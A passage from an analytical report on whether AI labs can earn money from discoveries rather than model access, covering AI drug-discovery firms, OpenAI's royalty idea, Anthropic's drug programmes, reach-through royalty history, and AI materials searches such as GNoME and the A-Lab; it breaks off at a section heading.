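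Recursion's royalty terms are good for such early work. Roche and Genentech would pay up to a high-single-digit percentage of sales, and Sanofi would pay a double-digit percentage. But Recursion has not yet collected any of these royalties because no partnered drug is on sale.

Recursion (2026) reported revenue of $74.7 million and a loss of $644.8 million for 2025. In the first half of 2026, revenue fell to $14.1 million and the loss was $248.5 million. Accumulated losses reached $2.32 billion by June 2026, more than four times the $500 million that partners had paid in total. This comparison understates the gap, because the $500 million includes payments to Exscientia before the merger, while the accumulated losses would normally exclude Exscientia's losses from that period.

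The companies merged partly to save money, expecting to cut costs by over $100 million a year. In May 2025 Recursion dropped nearly half of its drug programmes, including the most advanced one (Endpoints News' *Recursion cuts nearly half of its pipeline, including its most advanced program*). A month later it laid off a fifth of its staff (Fierce Biotech's *Recursion lays off 20% of staff in wake of pipeline cutbacks*).

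Recursion's best hope is now REC-4881, a pill for an inherited disease that fills the bowel with polyps and has no approved drug. In an early group of 12 patients, the median reduction in polyps was 43% after 12 weeks. The trial had no placebo group, but Recursion considered the result good enough to plan a phase 3 trial for the second half of 2027 (Griffith (2026), in *Recursion Secures FDA Alignment on Phase 3 Design for AI-Discovered FAP Drug*). The drug is "AI-discovered" only in a loose sense, because Takeda made the molecule years ago and Recursion's system found a new use for it.

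Investors are still willing to wait for returns. Recursion raised another $200 million in October 2026 and expects its cash to last into 2029, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026).

### Insilico and rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, based in Hong Kong, has the best-known trial of a drug whose target and design both came from AI. One set of models identified TNIK, a protein that nobody had established as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. Another set designed a molecule called rentosertib to block TNIK.

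*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) reports the phase 2a results. The double-blind trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety, and side effects were somewhat more common at the two higher daily doses than on placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which normally declines as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients who took the highest single dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in those on placebo.

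The result is encouraging, since existing drugs mostly just slow the decline. But each group had only 17 or 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could account for much of the difference, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that develops over years. A larger and longer trial will have to show whether the drug works.

Insilico's deals with Eli Lilly show how a seller can move from model access to discovery revenue. Lilly first licensed Insilico's software in 2023. A $100 million partnership followed in November 2025, according to Fierce Biotech's *Lilly further embraces Insilico’s AI tech*. In March 2026, Lilly agreed to pay $115 million upfront, with milestone payments that could bring the total to $2.75 billion, plus royalties (Bloomberg's *Insilico Shares Surge on AI Drug Development Deal with Eli Lilly* (2026)).

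Lilly's upfront payment to Insilico is about 4% of the deal's headline value, slightly above the 3% in Isomorphic's first two deals. In dollars, it is larger than the upfront payments from those two deals combined, possibly because Insilico already had molecules to sell. Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to a group of oral drugs in preclinical development. pharmaphorum's *Lilly puts up to $2.75bn into Insilico alliance* cites a *Financial Times* report that they include a GLP-1 drug, the class that includes the best-selling obesity treatments. None of the drugs has reached human trials, so Lilly is not paying for the rentosertib results, except perhaps to the extent that they improved Insilico's reputation.

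### Do AI-designed candidates succeed more often?

If AI made candidates much more likely to succeed, past earnings would be a poor guide to future ones. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic attempt to find out whether it does. By the end of 2023, 24 molecules from AI-focused companies had completed phase 1, and 21 of them succeeded, a rate of 80% to 90%. The usual rate for other drugs is 40% to 65%, according to Health Tech World's *AI-discovered drugs achieved higher success rate than those by humans* (2024). Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is very good at finding molecules with the properties a drug needs, such as not being toxic.

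The phase 2 success rate was about 40%, similar to the industry's historical rate or slightly above it. Only ten molecules had reached that phase, and four successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Roland reports a newer comparison with a fairer control group, which matches AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies with other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher share than in the control group. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to compare. Roland warns that few programmes have verified use of AI so far, and that industry-wide success rates have not changed.

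Raising only the phase 1 success rate, from the table's 52% to 75%, increases the overall chance of approval from about 8% to 11%. The royalty in the example would then be worth about $14 million instead of $9.5 million. That increase is far too small to make a company like Recursion profitable.

### Are trials the bottleneck?

Many people in the industry conclude that clinical trials, not discovery, now limit the number of new drugs. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) argues that the main obstacle is no longer scientific capability but "how clinical research is executed". The blogger Dubach writes of a "Phase II wall" that better molecule design does nothing to remove.

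Recursion's own numbers support this. It says its advanced candidates took about 17 months and 330 synthesised compounds each, compared with industry averages of 42 months and more than 2,500 compounds. If that is right, it saves about two years and a good deal of money on each candidate. But each drug still faces ten years of trials and review. At a 10% discount rate, receiving the same royalties 25 months sooner makes them only about 22% more valuable, while doubling the chance of passing phase 2 would make them twice as valuable.

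AI might speed up the trials themselves. Recursion reports that its AI agents have helped it enrol patients 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as historical benchmarks. Faster enrolment would reduce delays, but patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show whether it works.

A better reply is that discovery includes choosing the target, and that a badly chosen target is a major reason for failure in phase 2. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, Jayanth's summary for the consultancy BCG, argues that AI could raise success rates in phases 2 and 3 by improving the understanding of what drives a disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that the choice of target matters. It found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase 1 to approval if human genetics supported the link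 between their target and the disease, as it did for TYK2.

The ordinary phase 2 results so far are weak evidence against this reply. Roland notes that most of the AI-enabled programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically for a target that biologists already knew. Their results can show whether AI makes better molecules, but not whether it picks better targets. But genetic evidence is often public, so a lab with a private model has to find something in it that competitors miss. The targets that only its model can find will also tend to be those with the least supporting human evidence.

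In August 2026, Genentech took up the first brain-disease target from its work with Recursion, one that drug developers had not explored. Recursion must now design a molecule for it. If Recursion works at its usual speed and the trials take an average amount of time, the phase 2 results would arrive around 2035.

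## OpenAI's royalty proposal and Anthropic's own drug programmes

Recursion and AbCellera set out to sell discoveries and needed other money while they waited. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, already earn billions from model access, and in 2026 both looked for ways to earn money from discoveries too. OpenAI's executives suggested taking a share of what customers find with its models, while Anthropic began developing its own drugs.

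### What OpenAI proposed

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, raised the idea in January in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She described how OpenAI had added subscriptions for individuals and workplaces, then fees that rise with use, and most recently advertising and commerce. She expected new sources of revenue to appear as AI moved into drug discovery, energy and financial modelling. "Licensing, IP-based agreements, and outcome-based pricing will share in the value created," she wrote.

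The post did not explain how any of these would work. The Information reported that Friar said at the World Economic Forum in Davos that OpenAI could, for example, take a "license to the drug that is discovered" with its technology.

Some people took this to mean that OpenAI would claim a share of anything a scientist or entrepreneur found while using ChatGPT. Kevin Weil, a researcher at OpenAI, denied it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, Weil said Friar had meant licensing or IP-based partnerships, which large organisations had expressed interest in. Any such deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and would not affect individual users. OpenAI was not yet making such deals.

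Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at a conference on 3 February that OpenAI could cover a drug company's bill for using its models and then "get some royalty" on what the company discovered, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026). He confirmed that OpenAI had no such partnerships.

No royalty contract of this kind appears to have become public by early December 2026. OpenAI's main announced move in the field since the proposal was to buy Orchestra Bio in October to improve what it sells. Orchestra Bio's software helps drug developers coordinate their programmes, and OpenAI is combining it with Rosalind, its models and tools for life-science research.

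### What a royalty would have to be worth

In the earlier example of a drug candidate about to enter its first human trial, a 5% royalty on possible sales of $1 billion a year was worth about $9.5 million, or about $1.9 million per percentage point. If OpenAI covered $5 million of computing for that candidate under Altman's offer, it would need a royalty of about 2.6% to break even.

That rate is high, because it is a large part of what the drug's actual inventor could charge at this stage. The true break-even rate would be even higher, because many projects use computing for months and never produce a candidate.

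In her post, Friar calls computing power "the scarcest resource in AI" and argues that OpenAI would have grown faster with more of it. As long as that is true, OpenAI can't sell the computing power it provides in exchange for a royalty to a paying customer, so it gives up roughly the list price. It could accept less if it had spare capacity and serving the models cost it much less than the list price.

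The drug company gains most if it is short of cash. A large one can easily pay $5 million and would rather keep the 2.6%. A start-up might prefer to give up the royalty and save its money for the wet lab, but it is also more likely to run out of money before the drug reaches the market.

### Word for Stephen King

Albergotti (2026), in *Why OpenAI’s drug royalties proposal won’t work*, compares the plan to giving Stephen King a free copy of Microsoft Word in exchange for a share of his next book. He mainly argues that trials are the bottleneck, not discovery. He also thinks the models are still very inaccurate, largely because the data behind them are sparse and biologists do not know why cells and proteins behave as they do. He accepts that AI could help run trials, but expects only marginal savings.

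The comparison combines two objections, that the tool contributes little to the result and that the author could easily use a different one. The first depends on how good the models become. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases* reports that Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan thinks new AI models could cut drug development from twelve years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double the success rate from 8% to 16%. Together, those changes would make each percentage point of royalty worth about three times as much, or nearly $6 million. No trial record yet supports this forecast, but a tool that achieved those gains would have contributed far more to a drug than a word processor does to a novel.

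The second objection would apply even then. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sold models that could double the success rate, a drug company could pay any of them a monthly fee instead of a royalty. A supplier can demand a share of the product only if its customers can't get something equally good for less.

Altman answered that scientific discovery with AI may require "so much capital that maybe we think of ourselves as an investor". An investor gets a share because it paid for something and would have lost the money if the project had failed. It doesn't have to show that its money was more useful than anyone else's. This is a better argument for a share than claiming credit for the discovery, and it makes competition from other labs less of a problem, because those labs want to be paid in advance.

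Still, an investor's share depends on how much of the total cost it pays. For most drugs, computing costs far less than the trials. If OpenAI covered $5 million of computing and other investors covered the trials, those investors would expect to own nearly everything. To get a larger share, OpenAI would have to put in cash as well or find projects in which computing is the largest expense.

Schrödinger's payout from Nimbus shows that a supplier of computation can obtain a share of the proceeds, but Schrödinger held equity in Nimbus, which Schrödinger's chief executive had helped to found. Its position was much closer to that of the investor Altman described than to that of a vendor asking an existing customer for a royalty.

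### Reach-through royalties

Owners of biological research tools have tried similar terms, called reach-through royalties, for decades. A reach-through royalty is a payment on a product that someone found using the tool but that does not contain it. For example, a company that owns a screening test might ask for 2% of the sales of any drug the test identifies.

In *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* (1998), the legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg explained why both sides might want this. Researchers with little money can use the tool at once and pay only if they find something valuable, and the owner gets a chance at a much larger payment. Altman's proposal has the same attraction. But Heller and Eisenberg worried about projects that need many tools. If a product had a 16% profit margin, eight suppliers each taking 2% of sales would leave its developer with no profit.

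The best-known refusal came from academic scientists. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled two tools that geneticists wanted: Cre-lox, a method for deleting a gene only in chosen tissues of a mouse, and OncoMouse, a mouse that Harvard scientists had engineered to develop cancer. DuPont required users to give it rights in later discoveries, and some universities would not sign. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, intervened, and in 1998 DuPont agreed that NIH scientists and grant-holders could use Cre-lox for non-commercial research without giving it a claim on their results. DuPont later accepted similar terms for OncoMouse. In 1999 the NIH issued guidelines that discouraged the institutions it funds from agreeing to reach-through terms.

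The universities had good reasons to refuse. They could not know what they would discover, and a promise to DuPont could make a later discovery harder to license to anyone else. They also had a funder large enough to bargain for all of them.

Drug companies have sometimes fought the claims in court. Housey Pharmaceuticals owned patents on a method of screening for substances that block or activate a protein, and asked for royalties on the resulting drugs. A trial court rejected Bayer's argument that this was a misuse of the patents. But in 2003 a US federal appeals court ruled that a drug is not a product "made by" the screening method that identified it, so a company that used the method abroad could import the drug without infringing. A tool's owner therefore cannot rely on the patent to secure royalties on the drug, and needs the customer to agree to them by contract before using the tool.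 This fits Weil's point that any deal would be bespoke.

Other companies did obtain these royalties, mostly for tools that produce antibodies. In 2007 AstraZeneca and Astellas each agreed to pay Regeneron $20 million a year to use its VelocImmune mice, which carry human immune genes, plus a mid-single-digit royalty on any antibody drug they found. Dyax licensed large collections of antibody fragments on similar terms. It began to collect royalties after Eli Lilly's cancer drug Cyramza, which came from one of these collections, won approval in 2014.

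The mouse or the collection supplied the antibody that became the drug, or at least its first version, rather than just helping a scientist think. The antibody's origin was therefore clear. Few rivals could offer anything as good, and a customer would have needed years to build its own. Regeneron also collected its annual fees regardless of the results, so it did not have to choose between access revenue and a share of the discoveries.

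A general AI model may resemble either sort of tool, depending on how a customer uses it. If it designs the molecule that goes into trials, the lab has a case much like Regeneron's. More often, a chemist will use it to read papers, write code and check a calculation, perhaps alongside another lab's model. Nobody could then establish how much OpenAI had contributed to the drug. A contract can avoid this dispute by covering everything from a named programme, but the customer would then owe a royalty even on a drug that its own chemists had designed unaided.

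Judging by history, Albergotti seems right about ordinary customers but too pessimistic about a few specialised partnerships. A lab could probably get a share if its model clearly supplied the molecule and no competitor's model would do as well, or if the lab invested a lot of its own money.

### Anthropic buys its way into biology

Anthropic can avoid most of this bargaining in its own programmes because it owns the results and does not have to ask a customer for a share. Its first large step was to buy Coefficient Bio, a start-up that had been working in secret, in April 2026, reportedly for $400 million in stock, according to Ellis-Taitt. That is nearly five times what Lilly and Novartis together paid Isomorphic upfront, but only about two days of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

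When Anthropic launched Claude Science, its workbench for researchers, in June, it announced that it would look for drugs itself. The Decoder reports that the company planned to focus on preclinical work on diseases that drug companies consider unprofitable. Anthropic said that the work suited its mission and that first-hand experience would help it build better models and tools for the rest of the industry.

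Anthropic has also built a wet lab in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Eric Kauderer-Abrams, its head of life sciences, confirmed to Reuters (*Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026). The company can test Claude's designs there without waiting for a partner or showing the designs to one.

Anthropic, though, acquired its first drug programmes by buying Mithril Medicine in July. The company had one full-time employee, its founder Cody Tranbarger. Anthropic announced the purchase in late October without disclosing the price. 字母榜's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) describes how the company worked. Atlas Venture, which also backed Nimbus, provided money, part-time advisers provided scientific help, and 11 outside laboratories ran the experiments. Tranbarger chose the direction of the research and judged the results. Claude organised the contracts, tracked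 progress, sorted data, drafted emails and helped to plan experiments.

Mithril was working on two rare inherited muscle diseases, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy and alpha-dystroglycanopathy. In both, muscle cells lose their attachment to the supporting tissue around them, so the muscle is weak and easily damaged. Mithril's treatment is an antibody with two arms. One binds to the muscle cell and the other to the supporting tissue, connecting them where the natural attachment is missing.

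Tranbarger took the LAMA2 treatment from an idea to first tests in mice in less than 18 months. Mice on the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice and did about twice as well on some other measures of muscle strength. Four of the eight untreated mice died during the experiment, compared with one in the highest-dose group.

The difference in deaths is weaker evidence than it looks. If the treated group also had eight mice, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, more than a quarter of the time. The doubling of strength is more encouraging because it does not depend on the survival of two or three particular mice. Neither result shows that the antibody would work in a child, whose muscles are far larger and who would need treatment for years.

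Anthropic expects to be ready for a human trial no earlier than the end of 2028, according to 龙 in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. At the average pace of trials and review, a drug that entered trials then would reach the market in about 2039. Trials for rare diseases are often smaller, so a drug for one could arrive sooner, but it would also have few patients to pay for it.

Mithril is an imperfect example of earning revenue from discoveries. The idea for the treatment seems to have been Tranbarger's, and Claude mainly did work that would otherwise have needed several employees. Tranbarger got this help before Anthropic bought the company, and any other founder with access to Claude can do the same. The case therefore supports selling model access at least as much as it supports private drug discovery.

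### What six partners have done with Claude

Anthropic published Mithril's results alongside those of six outside partners. Anthropic describes these as research partnerships in which its own scientists took part, not as ordinary sales. 龙 gives the main figures from the announcement:

| Partner | What it used Claude for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generate Biomedicines | Redesigning part of the genetic instructions for CAR-T therapy, which turns a patient's immune cells against cancer | One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and cells made about 10 times as many receptors with it |
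| Divergence Labs | Designing antibodies that pull IgE, the molecule behind food allergies, off immune cells | About 35,000 designs in a month; in early screening 20 removed IgE, 3 of them better than the standard drug |
| BigHat Biosciences | Improving existing drug candidates | After about 1,010 variants in ten weeks, the best bound more than 10 times as well |
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting papers for regulators | Claude flagged all 11 problems that human reviewers had found in 1,061 pages, and 7 they had missed |
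| The Column Group | Judging which drug targets deserve research | Assessments of 45 pairs of a target and a disease |
| Bristol Myers Squibb | Planning early clinical trials and estimating their chance of success | A first analysis from one prompt, which would normally take people days |

The designs from Generate and Divergence come closest to discoveries. In Generate's laboratory tests, the redesigned cells also killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer. Generate wants to use CAR-T therapy against solid tumours, where it has worked much less well than in blood cancers, so cells that stay active for longer could be valuable. For Divergence, Claude turned the company's goal into a detailed plan and then produced the designs almost autonomously.

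BigHat's gains are harder to attribute to Claude. Its laboratory already combined AI with automated experiments, and partway through the project its researchers and Claude reanalysed the raw data and changed what they measured and how they tested it. That may have been the right decision, but without a second team doing the same work without Claude, nobody can tell how much of the tenfold improvement came from the model.

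Enveda's result is the easiest to price. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. In the test, the time people needed for the review fell from more than 25 hours to less than three. Claude also took four hours to draft one regulatory document that usually takes people about three months. Enveda benefits from this whether or not its drugs work, and it can pay for it with an ordinary subscription.

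Bristol Myers Squibb and The Column Group, an investment firm that is setting up a drug company called Pleiades, are using Claude for decisions that matter more financially. Choosing better targets and planning trials better could raise the phase 2 success rate. But the reported results are about how quickly Claude produced its assessments, and it will take years to find out whether the assessments were right. Bristol Myers Squibb and Anthropic plan to expand their work in 2027 to test whether AI can improve success in early development.

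All of these figures come from companies with an interest in making the work look good, and most of the projects have not reached human trials. None of the reported terms gives Anthropic a share of the partners' drugs, so its only certain gain is knowledge. In its announcement, Anthropic stresses how much it learned about where Claude still needs to improve, and it can use those lessons in a product it sells to everyone.

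### When a lab competes with its customers

A drug company that uses Claude may be sending its plans to a competitor now that Anthropic is entering drug discovery. EMARKETER's *Anthropic targets pharma with Claude Science platform and drug discovery ambitions* warns that this could worry drugmakers, although Anthropic's executives have said the company may keep to neglected diseases outside drugmakers' main business.

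The worry is greater than with most suppliers because a scientist who uses an AI model well has to describe the problem, and may upload unpublished data, failed experiments and the reasons for preferring one target to another. A company that sells microscopes learns none of this from its customers. The information is among the most valuable a discovery business can have, and if a competitor files a patent first, the scientist may lose the right to sell the result.

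A dispute in September 2026 illustrated the problem. Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026).

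He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search to a greater extent than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot see them, *The New York Times* reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. The databases are public, and two groups that search the same data for unusual relatives of CRISPR may well find the same one. Scientists often make simultaneous discoveries without AI. Anthropic's problem is that its customers cannot check, because it holds the records of what users typed, what went into training and what its staff asked the agents to do. Outsiders have to rely on its word or on an independent audit.

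As of early October nobody knew what the enzyme system does, so the argument was mainly about scientific credit. If a promising drug target were involved, the same events could lead to a lawsuit over billions of dollars. Even an honest lab would then have to prove it had found the target independently, which is difficult if the customer can produce a dated conversation describing it.

A lab can reduce the risk by separating its drug researchers from the staff who handle customer data, letting auditors inspect the separation, and promising in contracts not to work on a customer's targets. The contractual promise is the most reassuring of these, but a lab with hundreds of drug companies as customers could end up barred from working on most of the valuable targets. Neglected diseases are a sensible place to start partly because few customers would want such a promise for them.

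Anthropic's own drug plans do not seem to have put off drug companies so far. Novo Nordisk announced a collaboration with Anthropic in mid-September, three months after Anthropic revealed those plans. Novo will test Claude Science in its research and use Anthropic's models for software development, according to *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development* (Jensen, 2026). It did not disclose the financial terms. Novo mostly sells treatments for diabetes and obesity, so a programme for rare muscular dystrophies does not threaten it.

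That could change if the labs become more ambitious. Ellis-Taitt reports that Edward Kliphuis of the investment firm Sofinnova expects a frontier lab to buy a whole drug company in 2027. Such a lab would own medicines that compete directly with its customers' products, giving them good reason to move their most sensitive work to another lab or to a model they can run on their own computers. Isomorphic has less of this problem because it does not sell general access to its drug-design engine, although its partners still have to trust it with data.

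### Why both labs keep selling access

Anthropic has an interest in persuading shareholders that drug discovery will be profitable. In the prospectus for its share sale, it writes that AI could "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" and might cure diseases including cancer, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. Ellis-Taitt notes that Anthropic lists potential cures first among the benefits of AI. The passage describes a benefit to humanity rather than a source of income. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core business plan in the filing is to use AI to build better AI.

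The difference in scale makes this unsurprising. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The successful drug in the earlier example would earn $50 million a year in royalties, which Anthropic takes in every seven hours or less at that rate. Anthropic could make much more by keeping a drug and selling it itself, but probably not before the late 2030s.

Ending sales of access to Claude would not speed up Anthropic's drug development either. Claude can work for Anthropic's biologists and paying customers at the same time if there is enough computing power. Withdrawing access would give Anthropic some secrecy, but competitors could still use other labs' models to look for the same drugs. Anthropic would also lose the partners who show it where Claude fails and who have the trial data and experience it lacks.

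The two kinds of business can also support each other. A successful drug would help Anthropic sell Claude to other drug companies, and Anthropic is trying to widen their access to it. Its Life Sciences Verification Program lets trusted organisations use its most powerful models with looser safety restrictions for legitimate biological research, and it gives some researchers free credits. OpenAI's royalty idea depends on access more directly, because OpenAI would earn the royalty only by letting the drug company use its models. Friar presented licensing and outcome-based pricing as additions to "what we already sell".

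## New materials

New coolants and battery materials don't need clinical trials, so a lab could start earning from one sooner than from a drug. AI models have predicted hundreds of thousands of new compounds, but very few AI-designed materials have reached customers. This is partly because most of the work of turning a compound into a product comes after the prediction.

### From a compound to a product

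To count as a materials discovery, a compound has to be stable enough to exist and have a property that somebody wants. Suppose a model predicts that a compound would make a good cathode, the positive electrode of a battery. Chemists have to synthesise it, often by heating powders together, and finding a working recipe can take longer than finding the compound. They then test how much charge it holds and whether it survives hundreds of charging cycles. If it performs well, engineers scale up production from grams to tonnes while keeping the cost down and every batch the same.

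The last step is qualification, in which the battery maker builds cells with the new cathode, tests them for months or years, and decides whether to approve the material and its supplier. Regular sales begin only after approval.

Jonathan Godwin, who runs the materials company Orbital Industries, says developing a new cooling fluid would traditionally take "10 years and $100 million" (Kahn, 2026, *Orbital Industries, startup using AI to discover exotic new materials*). That is about as long as a drug spends in trials and review, at a small fraction of the cost.

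### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

The best-known AI search for materials is GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration), which Google DeepMind announced in November 2023. *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023) reported 2.2 million new crystals, including 380,000 judged stable.

GNoME learned from about 69,000 materials in the Materials Project, an open database led by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, according to *EmpireDB* (2024). It produced candidates by altering the structures of known crystals and by trying random arrangements of the atoms in a chemical formula. A neural network estimated each candidate's energy. The researchers checked the promising ones with density functional theory, a standard but slow way of calculating energies from quantum mechanics, and retrained the network on the results. *A Survey of AI for Materials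 Science* (2025) reports that the search found more than 45,000 crystal prototypes, or basic arrangements of atoms, that nobody had catalogued before.

A crystal counts as stable here if no mixture of other compounds made from the same atoms has a lower energy. Suppose the elements A and B form a compound AB with an energy of −1 electronvolt per atom, counting the pure elements as zero. A new compound, A₃B, could break down into AB and leftover A, which together average −0.5. If A₃B has an energy of −0.6, it should be stable. At −0.4, it will tend to break down, even though its energy is lower than that of the pure elements.

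The count of stable crystals depends on the cut-off and on how accurate the calculated energies are. The public list grew to 554,054 entries after DeepMind began to include crystals very slightly above the stability line, according to *Chemistry-resolved disagreement between Materials Project-compatible PBE(+U) and r2SCAN stability verdicts* (2026). That paper also compares GNoME's stability classifications with those from another version of the energy calculation, and the results differ more for some kinds of compound than for others.

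Stability is also weak evidence of usefulness. Diamond is useful but fails the stability test because graphite has a lower energy, and plenty of stable compounds have no known use. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024) and found scant evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were close variants of known compounds, and many contained scarce radioactive elements that manufacturers would not want in their products.

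DeepMind's best evidence for GNoME's predictions was that outside laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures (Silicon Republic, *DeepMind discovers millions of potential materials using AI*, 2023). This suggests that GNoME is often right about which compounds can exist, but the laboratories found these compounds without its help.

DeepMind contributed the 380,000 stable crystals to the Materials Project (Berkeley Lab, 2023) instead of trying to sell them. Other researchers now search them for useful materials, such as battery cathodes (*Screening novel cathode materials from the Energy-GNoME database*, 2025).

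### What the A-Lab made

On the day of the GNoME announcement, a team at Berkeley reported results from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory it had developed with DeepMind researchers. Software planned the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and machine learning identified each product from the way its crystals scattered X-rays. In 17 days the A-Lab tried to make 58 compounds and succeeded with 41 that the team described as new.

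Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, disputed the A-Lab's identifications. Elements that occupy separate positions in an ordered crystal can share positions at random in a disordered one, and the X-ray patterns of the two crystals may look almost the same. Leeman and colleagues found that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. According to Chemistry World, they concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

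Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied with new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples" but maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the A-Lab, but the same mistake would be expensive for a lab that sells discoveries, because it could file a patent on a compound it had never made.

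The A-Lab is still running. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, the lab's operators are installing a furnace system that will track each reaction as it happens. Until now, they have known only what went in and what came out.

Elsewhere, researchers still synthesize far fewer new materials than they predict. Helix (2026) describes a 2025 machine-learning search, led from Singapore, that yielded two new crystals. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) reports that the start-up Discovered Materials screened more than 500 candidates by computer for a benchmark, and that a grader of the recipes rated one plausible enough to try in a laboratory. No company appears to have put a GNoME crystal or an A-Lab compound on sale.

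### What the materials companies sell

Investors have put at least $1.48 billion into four companies that use AI to look for materials: Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs, CuspAI and Orbital Industries. None appears to have published its revenue.

Lila Sciences, which runs robotic laboratories in Massachusetts, had raised $550 million and was taking on its first customers when it published *Announcing the close of our Series A*. Customers bring a research problem and pay by the project, according to *Lila Sciences*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that analyses private companies. Lila also planned to offer access to its models and laboratories through business software, according to The Star's *Exclusive-AI lab Lila Sciences tops $1.3 billion valuation with new Nvidia backing* (2025). Most of this income would be closer to model access than to discovery revenue, because the customer pays for the search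 whatever it finds. Sacra expects Lila's profit margins to be well below those of a software company, since Lila has to pay for robots, scientists and model training.

Lila could earn more by keeping a stake in what it discovers. Sacra's *Lila retains stakes in discoveries* mentions catalysts that avoid platinum-group metals, which Lila could license or build a company around. On 1 December 2026, Amazon committed up to $100 million to a programme that pairs its researchers with Lila's laboratories to test coolants, fuels, packaging and quantum materials, Newsroom America reports. That sum covers the whole programme, so Lila's revenue from it may be much smaller.

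Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped to create GNoME, founded Periodic Labs with Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI. The company announced a $300 million seed round in September 2025, according to its law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2025). gentic.news' *Periodic Labs hits $7.5B valuation* reports that it was later seeking at least $500 million more at a valuation of $7.5 billion. The venture firm a16z says in *Investing in Periodic Labs* that the company has customers in space, defence and semiconductors, and that it helps chip makers with heat. That sounds like selling research help and software rather than a new material.

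Fedus argues that Periodic needs its own laboratory because published papers are poor training data. In an interview summarised in 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), he says that papers leave out crucial details of the recipe and almost never report failures. If he is right, Periodic's failed experiments give it valuable data that competitors can't get from published papers. In September 2026, Periodic released Neon, a model trained partly on its laboratory's data to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, the step the critics faulted at the A-Lab. Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

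CuspAI, in Cambridge, England, comes closer to selling discoveries, because it designs materials to order. Its chief executive, Chad Edwards, said it could produce a new material within six months of a customer's request, according to *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million* (Kahn, 2025). The Finnish chemicals company Kemira wanted a way to remove PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants called "forever chemicals", from water. According to *CuspAI* (Coyne, 2026), a post by one of the company's investors, CuspAI narrowed roughly 300 trillion possible structures to 20 designs that are now going into development. These designs are still far from being sold.

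CuspAI raised $450 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $2.6 billion (Latham & Watkins, *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B*, 2026). On 20 July it also launched a coalition of more than 45 companies and laboratories, including Nvidia, Meta, Samsung and Hyundai, to pool data and computing power (Dina, *CuspAI signs up Nvidia and Meta for AI materials push*, 2026). The partners' statements in imec's *CuspAI launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a global network to accelerate breakthrough discoveries* do not mention payments. Mitsui Chemicals says it is committed to "internalizing cutting-edge technologies", which suggests it wants the tools as much as the materials. Hyundai and the investment arms of Nvidia and Samsung also own shares in CuspAI, so part of what it has received from its partners is investment, not revenue.

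### Orbital's private model

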